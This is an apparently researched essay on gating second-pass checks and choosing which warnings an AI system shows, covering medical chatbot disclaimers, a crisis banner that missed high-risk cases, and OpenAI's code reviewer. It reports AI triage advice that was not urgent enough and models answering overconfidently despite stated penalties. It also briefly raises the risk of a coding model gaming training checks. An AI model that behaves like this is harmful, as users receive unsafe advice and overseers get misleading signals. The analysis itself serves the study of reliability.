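Measuring semantic entropy by sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, which can be more than skipping a second pass would save. Researchers have therefore trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state while it writes a single answer. Neither approach can detect an error that the model makes every time.

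Finally, a gate can prompt the model with its own answer and a question about whether it is correct, then measure the probability of "True". This check is itself a short second pass. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) avoids it by using the model's uncertainty about its first answer to trigger a single further attempt.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out how to use such a signal when a reliable but resource-intensive check is also available. They assume that the signal gives each answer a calibrated probability of being right. The best policy then has two thresholds. Suppose the penalties are 1 for using the reliable check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer and 5 for rejecting a right one. The system should accept answers that score above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to the reliable check.

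This policy saves money only if the check's scores are sharp as well as calibrated, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. A calibrated check could give every answer the same middling score, and the policy would then send them all to the expensive check.

When the threshold is very low, no realistic signal is precise enough to show which answers can skip the check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.12% of a group of answers are wrong, a developer would need to examine about 2,500 of them and find no errors. Checking every answer with stakes that high is simpler. At a threshold of 40%, few answers from a good model will look doubtful enough to check. Signals are most useful between these extremes, for example when an error costs 200 units and the threshold is 5.7%.

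### What happened when researchers tested them

A self-verification question is worth asking only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than the probabilities the model has already computed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares the two approaches using five small open models on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Both probability scores come from the model's first pass, but only one adjusts for answer length.

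| Model and test | Probability, adjusted for length | Probability, unadjusted | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Self-verification worked well for some models on the science questions. On TruthfulQA it was less reliable, and TinyLlama was more likely to endorse its wrong answers than its right ones. The unadjusted probability, which requires no second pass, ranked answers better than self-verification in seven of the ten combinations of model and test. Rewording the verification question raised Qwen-1.5B's result on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

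Even where self-verification ranked answers better, the better method depended on how many questions the system had to answer. When Qwen-7B answered the 80% of science questions it was most confident about, 27.1% of its answers were wrong with self-verification and 23.5% with the unadjusted probability. But when errors were limited to 10%, the system could answer 46% of the questions with self-verification and 33% with the unadjusted probability. Some of the difference may come from the answers themselves, because the unadjusted probability was also used to choose its own answers. Larger models may judge their answers better, and results could differ for long free-text answers.

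Rakasi and colleagues tested whether a gate improves the final result. They had three small models write code and used a probe for semantic entropy to find doubtful solutions. The system replaced each doubtful solution with new attempts, up to a limit of five, until one scored low enough on the probe. This lowered the share of problems solved by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. According to the researchers, the probe was too weak to tell wrong solutions from right ones that looked uncertain, so the system often replaced a correct solution with a wrong one.

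When the system instead kept trying until the code passed its tests, the share of problems solved rose by 6 to 26 points. That comparison favours the tests, since the benchmarks also use tests to judge correctness. The only signal that correlated strongly with correctness had the same advantage, because the researchers calculated it by running the tests on several attempts. The samples also seem to have been small, since the reported changes on one benchmark are multiples of about 3.2 points, as a set of 31 problems would produce.

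Zhang trained gates to decide whether to revise an answer, using examples where the effect of revision was known. The gates used signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. The table gives the accuracy of four models without revision, with revision of every answer, and with a gate.

| Model and benchmark | First answers | Always revise | Gate |
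|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

The gate worked best for Qwen2.5-7B, where it kept useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. For Llama, it added only 0.6 points to the gain from revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, it left accuracy unchanged and missed a gain of more than 27 points. Revising every answer would have lowered the other coding model's accuracy by 41 points. The gate prevented nearly all of that loss, but keeping the first answers would have been slightly better.

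A developer should therefore compare a gate with both never revising and always revising. Zhang also tested a procedure that picked one of these three policies for each model and benchmark. In 10 of 82 cases, it was less accurate than the first answers. All these figures are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the data used to tune the gate were separate from the test data. The figures also give a spoiled answer no more weight than a missed repair and leave out the computation each policy uses, so they don't show which policy would be best under other assumptions.

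### Errors made with confidence

A gate triggered by uncertainty will miss confident errors, which are common. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers that models gave even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. Models gave between 9% and 43% of these answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recur across settings and that existing remedies do little against them.

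Confident answers can still be worth checking. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model is highly certain of 800 answers, including 25 of the wrong ones. A gate that checks only the other 200 answers will miss those 25 errors. About 3% of the confident answers are wrong, which is far above the 0.12% threshold for an error that costs 10,000 and far below the 40% threshold for one that costs 20. Under the expected-value rule, the model would check the confident answers in the first case and skip them in the second.

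A model asked to recheck its own confident errors will probably repeat them, so those checks should use outside evidence where possible. A system can also check a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm does this and adjusts its thresholds based on the results. In their tests on maths and puzzles, it was about as reliable as using the more thorough check every time, while using it much less often.

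### When the gate misjudges the stakes

A model that estimates the stakes of a query can get them wrong. In the ketoacidosis cases, a tool that rated the patient as able to wait two days would probably not have rated the query as urgent either. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that in borderline cases the tool's advice changed much more often when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three recent chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in 8% to 22% of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems.

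Models can also overestimate the stakes. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary from a US association of family doctors, reports that ChatGPT Health rated 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. For a gate, though, overestimating the stakes usually does much less harm than underestimating them. In the example at the start of this section, if 5% of answers are wrong, treating a 10,000-unit error as a 20-unit one means skipping a check worth about 244 units on average, while the opposite mistake means running a check that loses about 5. When the stakes are unclear, a gate should therefore treat them as high, as long as its false alarms do little harm.

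Fixed triggers, such as a drug dose, a legal deadline or a command that deletes files, can also help because they don't depend on the model detecting the danger. *UtilityBench* (2026) combines judgments from several model families to rate how serious an error would be, because one model's ratings can reflect its own biases. It also has the models compare cases with each other, which puts all the cases on one scale.

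Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not make it decline when it should. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a right answer would score 1 point, "I don't know" would score 0 and a wrong answer would lose as many as 100. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. A model that answered every question and got 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, compared with 0 for always declining. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, but the result suggests that a gate should do this calculation outside the model instead of telling the model the penalty and relying on it to decline.

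Training worked better than instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues included the penalty when training a small model on hard maths problems. Raising it from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the model declined about a third of the problems. A gate can send each problem that gets an "I don't know" to a second pass. Passing declined problems to versions of the model trained with lower penalties gave 90% accuracy, close to that of taking the most common of 16 answers, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

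### Why not check everything?

Cheaper computation alone would not justify running a second pass on every answer. In the example, making the pass free lowers the threshold for a 20-unit error only from 40% to 33%, because most of the pass's downside comes from false alarms. A free critic that raises as many false alarms as before would still do more harm than good on most routine answers.

Checking every answer makes sense if the second pass uses few resources and false alarms do little harm. Suppose the system checks silently and looks up each objection before acting on it, so that a false alarm means a loss of 1 unit instead of 50, and the pass itself a loss of 0.01. The threshold for a 20-unit error then falls to about 1%, and a gate may not be worth building. The main remaining drawback is delay, which matters more to someone waiting for a reply than to someone who has asked for a report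 by the next morning.

A policy of checking everything also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails or is unavailable. Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that had stored some facts that were now wrong. Verifying every fact still let harmful actions through in 24% of cases, probably because some facts could not be verified and some checks gave wrong results. Their gate, which could also decline to act, let none through and spent 38% less on verification. Both methods approved every safe action.

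## Why a warning on every answer tells the reader nothing, and which warnings to show

Putting a warning on every answer would not help readers tell wrong answers from right ones, because both would carry one. When a second pass raises a concern, the system therefore has to decide whether to show it.

### How much a flag should change the reader's mind

The likelihood ratio of a flag measures how informative it is. It is the chance that the flag appears on a wrong answer divided by the chance that it appears on a right one. For a critic, that means recall *r* divided by the false-alarm rate *f*. By Bayes' rule, a flag should multiply the odds that the answer is wrong by this ratio:

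odds after the flag = odds before the flag × *r*/*f*

The imaginary critic with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate has a likelihood ratio of 8. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8 to 19, or a probability of about 30%, which is the critic's precision.

If a flag appears on every answer, *r* and *f* are both 100% and the ratio is 1. A reader who thought there was a 5% chance of an error should still think so after reading the flag. A flag that appeared at random on half of all answers would also have a ratio of 1, so showing fewer flags helps only if wrong answers are flagged at a higher rate than correct ones.

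The ratio also depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a chatbot adds a warning to every answer about drug doses and to no others. Answers with the warning may well be wrong more often than answers without it. But a doctor who asks about a dose learns nothing from the warning, because the doctor already knows the question is about a dose and every dosing answer has the same warning.

Some medical advice from chatbots carries a nearly constant warning. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patient questions to four models. A doctor and a psychologist had judged 34% of the questions to be of low urgency, yet 97% of the 908 responses advised seeing a professional. Even if every response without that advice answered a low-urgency question, the advice would raise the probability that a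 question was more urgent only from 66% to 68%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1.

Advice to see a doctor *urgently* was much more informative. It appeared in 213 responses, only 15 of which answered low-urgency questions. Its likelihood ratio was about 6.8, which raised the probability that a question was above low urgency from 66% to 93%. The researchers didn't assess whether the answers were right, so these figures concern only the urgency of the question. GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and its agreement with doctors was sometimes only moderate.

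In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) tested whether disclaimers pointed to harmful answers. Each model answered ten descriptions of eye symptoms five times. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often a case drew a disclaimer and how often the answers were potentially harmful. It added a disclaimer to all five answers about dry eye, none of which were harmful, but to none of its five answers about sudden double vision, which were all potentially harmful. For ChatGPT-4o, harmful answers were slightly more common in cases with fewer disclaimers, though with only ten cases this may be chance. A reader could not have used either model's disclaimers to find the dangerous answers.

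### What a standing disclaimer can still do

The argument from likelihood ratios depends on readers already knowing roughly how often the chatbot is wrong. A newcomer who believes it is never wrong would learn something from a standing disclaimer that it makes mistakes, and more from one that gave the error rate. But the disclaimer changes that person's view of every answer equally, and repeating it adds nothing once they have learned it. This is a reason to show it when people start using the system.

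A disclaimer can also make clear that the user is responsible for checking the answer. Reis and colleagues take the frequency of disclaimers as a sign that developers are aware of their legal risks. A permanent line at the bottom of the screen can establish the user's responsibility, even though it won't help the user find errors.

People may also need a reminder of something they already know. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked simulated voice assistants about medication. When the assistant added that they should talk to a physician before acting on its advice, participants more often said they would contact a professional. This is the best evidence for disclaimers here, but it concerns only what people said they would do. All the advice in the experiment was harmful, so the researchers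 couldn't test whether the disclaimer would also put people off good advice.

Other studies have found weaker effects. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot conversations on common health problems. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The study was exploratory, and the conversations differed in other ways too, so it can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

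Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the notice that ChatGPT displays: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The researchers used ChatGPT to prepare a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics for participants to read. Adding the notice did not significantly change participants' trust in AI-generated information or how far the article influenced their reasoning. The statistical evidence for no effect on trust was weak, so a small effect is possible.

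A longer warning, which explained why AI systems produce biased or false content, did lower participants' general trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's misleading content did reduce its influence. People can therefore become more suspicious of AI in general and still believe the particular claim they are reading.

These results support distinguishing general notices, which describe the system and are the same on every answer, from specific flags, which concern a claim in one answer. Labels on news headlines show a similar difference. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy and participants' intention to share them by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headlines were true or false. Labelling false headlines as false had an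 effect of 9.33 points. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that messages were about equally persuasive whether participants thought an expert AI model had written them, thought a human policy expert had, or saw no label.

### Are medical disclaimers disappearing?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. They also report a fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match their results for the four individual models, which average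 about 10%.

Much of the difference from the 97% that Reis and colleagues found arises because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, which made up most of what Reis and colleagues counted. But definitions can't explain every difference. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* also counted explicit statements about a model's limits and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's responses about hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for late-2024 OpenAI models on chest X-rays and skin images. The prompts and model versions may account for some of that gap.

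*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports newer tests, in which 82.8% of text answers about low back pain included disclaimers. Several leading models that almost always gave disclaimers in text gave none when they interpreted images. So it isn't clear that disclaimers are disappearing from medical answers in general.

A decline in disclaimers would matter most if the lost ones had been informative. Some probably were, since the models Sharma and colleagues tested gave more disclaimers for high-risk images than for low-risk ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous.

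Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case. Only the adaptation would help a reader who already knows that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The researchers also worry that models with higher diagnostic accuracy gave fewer disclaimers. That could mislead people into trusting those models too much, but warnings should be rarer where errors are rarer, as long as they still appear on the remaining errors.

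### When a concern is worth showing

A specific flag can still be a waste of the reader's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI post about automated code review, give a rule for choosing which concerns to show. Let *q* be the chance that a concern is right, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of verifying it and *D* the damage from a false alarm. The expected value of showing the concern is

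*qS* − *V* − (1 − *q*)*D*

The reader pays *V* whether or not the concern is right. Setting the expression to zero and solving for *q* gives the precision at which a flag breaks even:

*q\** = (*V* + *D*) / (*S* + *D*)

Suppose a correct flag saves a programmer 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The flag is worth showing if its chance of being right is above 15/70, or about 21%. If a correct flag would save only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 15/20, or 75%. The table shows how other changes affect the threshold.

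| Saving if right (minutes) | Cost of verifying | Damage from a false alarm | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 100% |

In the second row, a false alarm does as much damage as a correct flag prevents, which might happen if the reader changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the last row, checking takes as much time as the flag could save, so even a flag that is certainly right doesn't help. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

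The imaginary critic had a precision of about 30% when 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong. If each correct flag saved the reader 60 minutes, showing the flags would save nearly 6 minutes per flag on average. The reader would instead lose about 9 minutes per flag if each correct one saved only 10. When 300 answers were wrong, precision was 77%, and the flags would be barely worth showing even if each correct one saved 10 minutes.

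A developer can do better than this by applying the rule to each concern separately, if the critic can estimate how likely each one is to be right. These estimates must be calibrated. Suppose a critic gives its concerns an 80% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. With a saving of 10 minutes, the threshold is 75%, so the system would show them all. The reader would lose an average of 3 minutes on each.

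Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because people stop using tools that are slow or noisy. They also let developers adjust the balance through instructions, which makes sense because the right threshold for showing a warning depends on the project. An uncertain concern could be worth an hour's investigation in banking software but no attention in a script that will run only once.

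### How flags weaken one another

The display rule applies to each concern separately, but readers often receive several. If each additional flag makes them less likely to act on the others, a critic that finds more errors can prevent fewer. Suppose an answer contains ten errors. A selective critic flags six of them, and the reader acts on 90% of its correct flags, which stops 5.4 errors on average. A more thorough critic flags nine, but it also raises so many poor concerns that the reader acts on only half of the correct ones, which stops 4.5 errors on average.

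The number of errors stopped is proportional to recall multiplied by the share of correct flags readers act on. In this example, raising recall from 60% to 90% is worthwhile only if readers still act on more than 60% of the correct flags. The required share would be higher if the calculation included the time readers spend on the additional false alarms.

A flag can therefore pass the display rule and still make the reader worse off. Suppose an answer already has three flags, each worth 20 minutes on average if the reader looks into it. A fourth would be worth 4 minutes on its own but would lower the chance that the reader looks into each of the others from 90% to 80%. The expected loss is 3 × 20 × 0.1, or 6 minutes, so adding the fourth flag leaves the reader at least 2 minutes worse off on average.

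This harm is easy to overlook when different teams add warnings to the same product. A team that builds a privacy check can count the privacy problems it catches, but it won't see the wrong drug dose that someone misses because of the check's warnings. One solution is to set a shared limit on warnings from all the checks, so that showing more from one leaves room for fewer from the others.

The percentages in these examples are invented. The New York records and the alarm experiments described earlier make some loss of attention plausible, but the size of the effect in chat is unknown. A developer could measure it by adding low-value flags to randomly chosen answers and recording whether readers still act on the important ones.

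### Showing less, and being more specific

A system can ease the competition by dividing flags into tiers by severity and interrupting the reader only for the most serious. The tiers have to separate the cases that matter from the rest. The urgent tier in the medical responses did this fairly well, with a likelihood ratio of 6.8, but the severity labels in Song's comparison of reviewers had a ratio of only about 1.3. A critic can also describe an invented fault as critical, so a system should estimate both how severe a fault is and how likely it is to be real before it interrupts anyone.

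A limit on the number of flags forces the system to rank its concerns. If it can show only two, it should choose those with the highest expected value, which are not always the most likely to be right. With the times assumed in the example above, a concern with a 40% chance of saving an hour is worth 13 minutes, while one with a 95% chance of saving 10 minutes is worth 4. A fixed limit becomes dangerous when an answer has many serious faults. If six concerns are serious and probably right, the system should withdraw or rewrite the answer instead of showing two of them.

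Several critics, or one critic over several rounds, often report the same error in different words. Merging these reports loses no information, and the reader needs to see the error only once. Agreement between critics may justify more confidence in the concern, but less than if the critics were independent, because models often make the same mistakes. The system can also avoid repeating a flag the user has already checked and dismissed, unless the facts have changed.

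Silent correction uses none of the reader's attention. It suits errors that can be checked against outside evidence, such as a wrong valacyclovir dose, provided that the check rarely makes a right answer wrong. But a doctor who has already read the first answer may have acted on it, and needs to be told that the dose has changed.

When the system can't settle the matter itself, it can name the one claim the reader should verify. "Consult a professional before taking any medication" would be useless to the doctor treating the patient with shingles. A more useful flag would read: "Check the dose. The label gives 1 gram every 24 hours at this creatinine clearance." The doctor can confirm that quickly, and can more easily dismiss the flag if it is wrong. In the table, the precision needed to flag a 10-minute concern falls from 75% to 25% when the time to verify it drops from 5 minutes to 1 and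 the damage from a false alarm drops from 10 to 2.

The flag should link to a source passage, and the system should check that the passage supports the concern before showing either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, cites evidence that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but also that citations can increase trust when the support is weak. A critic that cites the wrong row of the valacyclovir label could make a false alarm more convincing.

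### How readers respond to expressed doubt

A model can also express doubt in the answer itself, with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". These are useful if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. If every answer begins with "I think", the phrase, like a standing disclaimer, doesn't help the reader tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Such phrases can change how much people rely on an answer, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw trivia questions and only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's…", then decided whether to rely on the hidden answer. The wording was their only evidence about the answer, so the experiment probably overstates how much wording affects people who can read the whole answer. In three other versions, participants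 saw the assistant's response and got feedback on each of 50 decisions, so they could learn how reliable the assistant was.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Readers saw the model's explanation of each answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate it, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

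The researchers also had the models rewrite their explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were older, and the researchers had chosen questions to cover a wide range of confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. Readers may overestimate accuracy by a different amount in ordinary use. Still, the result suggests that a few words matched to the model's confidence can partly replace a flag.

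Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that put its stated confidence into words would therefore express too little doubt on hard questions, where a warning is most useful, and too much on the easiest ones.

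Readers may also not notice when an answer is tentative. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even when its wording was tentative. They trusted the inaccurate advice less, but in one conversation about a headache with visual disturbance, 36% still agreed that inaccurate advice was accurate. The researchers decided which advice was inaccurate without asking a clinician. A hedge at the start of a fluent paragraph may have less effect than a separate flag beside the doubtful claim.

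### A crisis banner that appeared in the wrong cases

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, can show a banner that directs people to a suicide and crisis lifeline. This warning is specific, and it is very useful if it reaches the right person. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the banner in the triage study described earlier, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

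One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, although those results did not reduce the danger. The added text seems to have interfered with whatever triggers the banner.

The researchers then extended the test to 14 case descriptions, and the banner appeared for only four. Six of the descriptions included active suicidal thoughts and a method, which indicate a more immediate danger. The banner appeared for one of those six and three of the other eight. Its likelihood ratio as a sign of the more dangerous cases was therefore about 0.4. A ratio below 1 means the banner was less likely to appear when the danger was greater.

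In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". With so few cases, the difference between one in six and three in eight could easily be chance. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger, because adding irrelevant test results switched it off in every response.

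OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect typical use of the tool. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said the company built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access. Follow-up questions might well improve its triage advice, but someone in a crisis may send only one message, and the cases already contained the information that should have triggered the banner.

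The study tested the tool at one point in time, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Newer models make fewer triage mistakes, but that doesn't show whether the crisis banner now works, because a separate mechanism may control it.

A rule that shows the lifeline banner whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts would be more dependable. It would produce more false alarms, but the display rule requires a precision close to zero here, because a false alarm wastes a few seconds of the reader's time and a missed case could lead to a death. The banner would then appear on every answer of this kind, so readers could not learn from it how serious their own case was. It would still be worth showing because it gives a phone number to someone who may need it.

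### When silence is taken as approval

The more selective a system is about its flags, the more errors it leaves unmarked. Suppose a developer filters the imaginary critic's reports so that readers see flags on 20 of the 50 real errors and only 5 false alarms. Precision rises from 30% to 80%, which makes each flag worth reading. But 30 of the 975 answers without a flag are wrong, about 3%, compared with about 1% before the filter. Since 5% of all answers are wrong, a missing flag should reassure the reader only a little.

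Readers may take too much comfort from the absence of a warning. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean code review as a guarantee of safety. People who have found a system's flags reliable may be especially likely to do so, because they have seen it catch real errors and have had no reason to notice the ones it missed. Meyer uses "reliance" to mean not acting when a system gives no warning, and here that reliance is misplaced.

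An answer can also lack a warning for several reasons. The critic may have found no problem, the filter may have removed the critic's warning, or the gate may never have run the check. A doctor who sees an unflagged dose can't tell which of these happened.

Adding "No problems found" to every unflagged answer would make the misunderstanding worse. In the example, the message would appear on 97.5% of answers, including 60% of the wrong ones. It would give almost as little information as a standing disclaimer, but would encourage trust instead of caution. A more useful note would tell the doctor what was checked and what still needs checking, such as "Dose checked against the label for this patient's kidney function. Drug interactions not checked."

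## Code: reviewers that comment less and are heeded more

Warnings about code are easier to check than most, because someone can often run the program and see whether it fails. Researchers can also count how often a comment led to a change. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before it joins the shared code. The review software keeps every comment, reply and later edit.

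Running a program can show that a function crashes, but not whether the team needed the function. A record of which comments led to code changes can also mislead, since people sometimes change correct code because of a bad comment.

### Google's limit on useless warnings

Companies struggled with useless warnings about code long before language models could write them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to get Google's programmers to use FindBugs, a static analysis tool, which searches code for likely mistakes without running it. In 2006, a team put its results on a dashboard, which few people used. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were real but too unimportant to fix. The team then posted warnings as comments during code review.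 Google dropped this in 2011, partly because useless warnings had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Google's later system limits "effective false positives", which are warnings that lead to no positive action from the developer, even if they are correct. A check that can stop a program from compiling must produce none, while a check that comments during code review may produce up to 10%. Each comment has "Please fix" and "Not useful" buttons. If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a check goes above 10%, Google turns the check off until its author improves it.

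In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day, a ratio of about 5%. The true share of useless warnings was probably higher, because developers who ignore a warning may not click either button.

Complaints can also reveal that a correct warning is badly worded. One check warned developers when they gave a function too many arguments for its template. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the arguments matched the placeholders in the template. The warning was always right, because the function recognised only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after Google explained this in the message.

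### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI's code reviewer, described by Trębacz and colleagues in December 2025, is a language model that checks every pull request in the company's internal repositories for serious mistakes of any kind. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex cloud, a version of OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. Comments on human-written changes lead to a code change 53% of the time.

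Out of 1,000 pull requests from Codex, 640 would get no comment. If the other 360 got one comment each, about 166 would lead to a change and 194 would not. Google counts ignored warnings toward its 10% limit, so a Google check that developers ignored that often would be far over it.

The comparison is rough, because Google's click ratio leaves out people who ignore a warning without clicking. Developers can also react to OpenAI's comments, and more than 80% of their reactions were positive, but the share of complaints could still exceed Google's limit. OpenAI's reviewer may not need to meet that limit, because under the display rule in the previous section, a comment that could prevent a serious failure is worth showing at a much lower precision than one that saves a minute. A fixed limit makes more sense for Google's simple checks, where each warning usually saves little and a noisy check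 can damage trust in the other checks.

All of these are the company's own figures, and a changed line doesn't prove that there was a bug. The author may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing, especially if Codex can make the edit. The author may also leave a line unchanged even though the comment was right. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described thinking at first that a comment was wrong and finding only after an hour's investigation that it was right. A busy developer might well have dismissed it, and it would have been counted as a failure.

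Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes. This would be better evidence that the reviewer works, but they give no figures for it.

The difference between 46% and 53% could arise because the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or because people take less care over code they didn't write. The reviewer may also miss more of Codex's errors, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The share of comments that lead to changes doesn't measure this, since it leaves out errors the reviewer never mentioned. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check.

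### Why it helps to see and run the whole program

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), sometimes with a little surrounding code. This is fast, but it doesn't show the model how the change affects the rest of the program.

Suppose a programmer changes a function to return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a customer has no orders. The diff may look fine, but a billing page elsewhere in the program needs a list and will now crash. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find that page. Access can also prevent false alarms. If another change divides a customer's spending by the number of orders, a reviewer that sees only the diff may warn about dividing by zero. A reviewer with the repository might find that an earlier step already removes customers without orders. If the result is still unclear, the reviewer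 can run the code on a customer who has none.

When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Asking a critic to report more or fewer problems usually improves one of these and worsens the other, as with CriticGPT. Extra evidence can improve both because it helps the critic tell real errors from harmless code that looks wrong. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

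The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration. A company that shortens reviews to save money might therefore still catch most of the serious bugs but show its developers more false alarms. Shortening reviews is riskier for Codex's own code, where the share of bugs found fell faster as the reviewer used less computation. This test used only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many other bugs the reviewer missed.

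OpenAI also uses automated checks when it trains models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that those checks can be over-sensitive. A false alarm during training gives good code a low score, but nobody has to read it. A missed bug is worse because it rewards the model for writing bad code. Training checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. When it guesses wrong, a person has to deal with the false alarm, which is another reason for OpenAI to accept lower recall from the deployed reviewer. But even training checks should not be too sensitive, because the coding model might learn to satisfy them by writing overly cautious code.

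### Which comments developers act on

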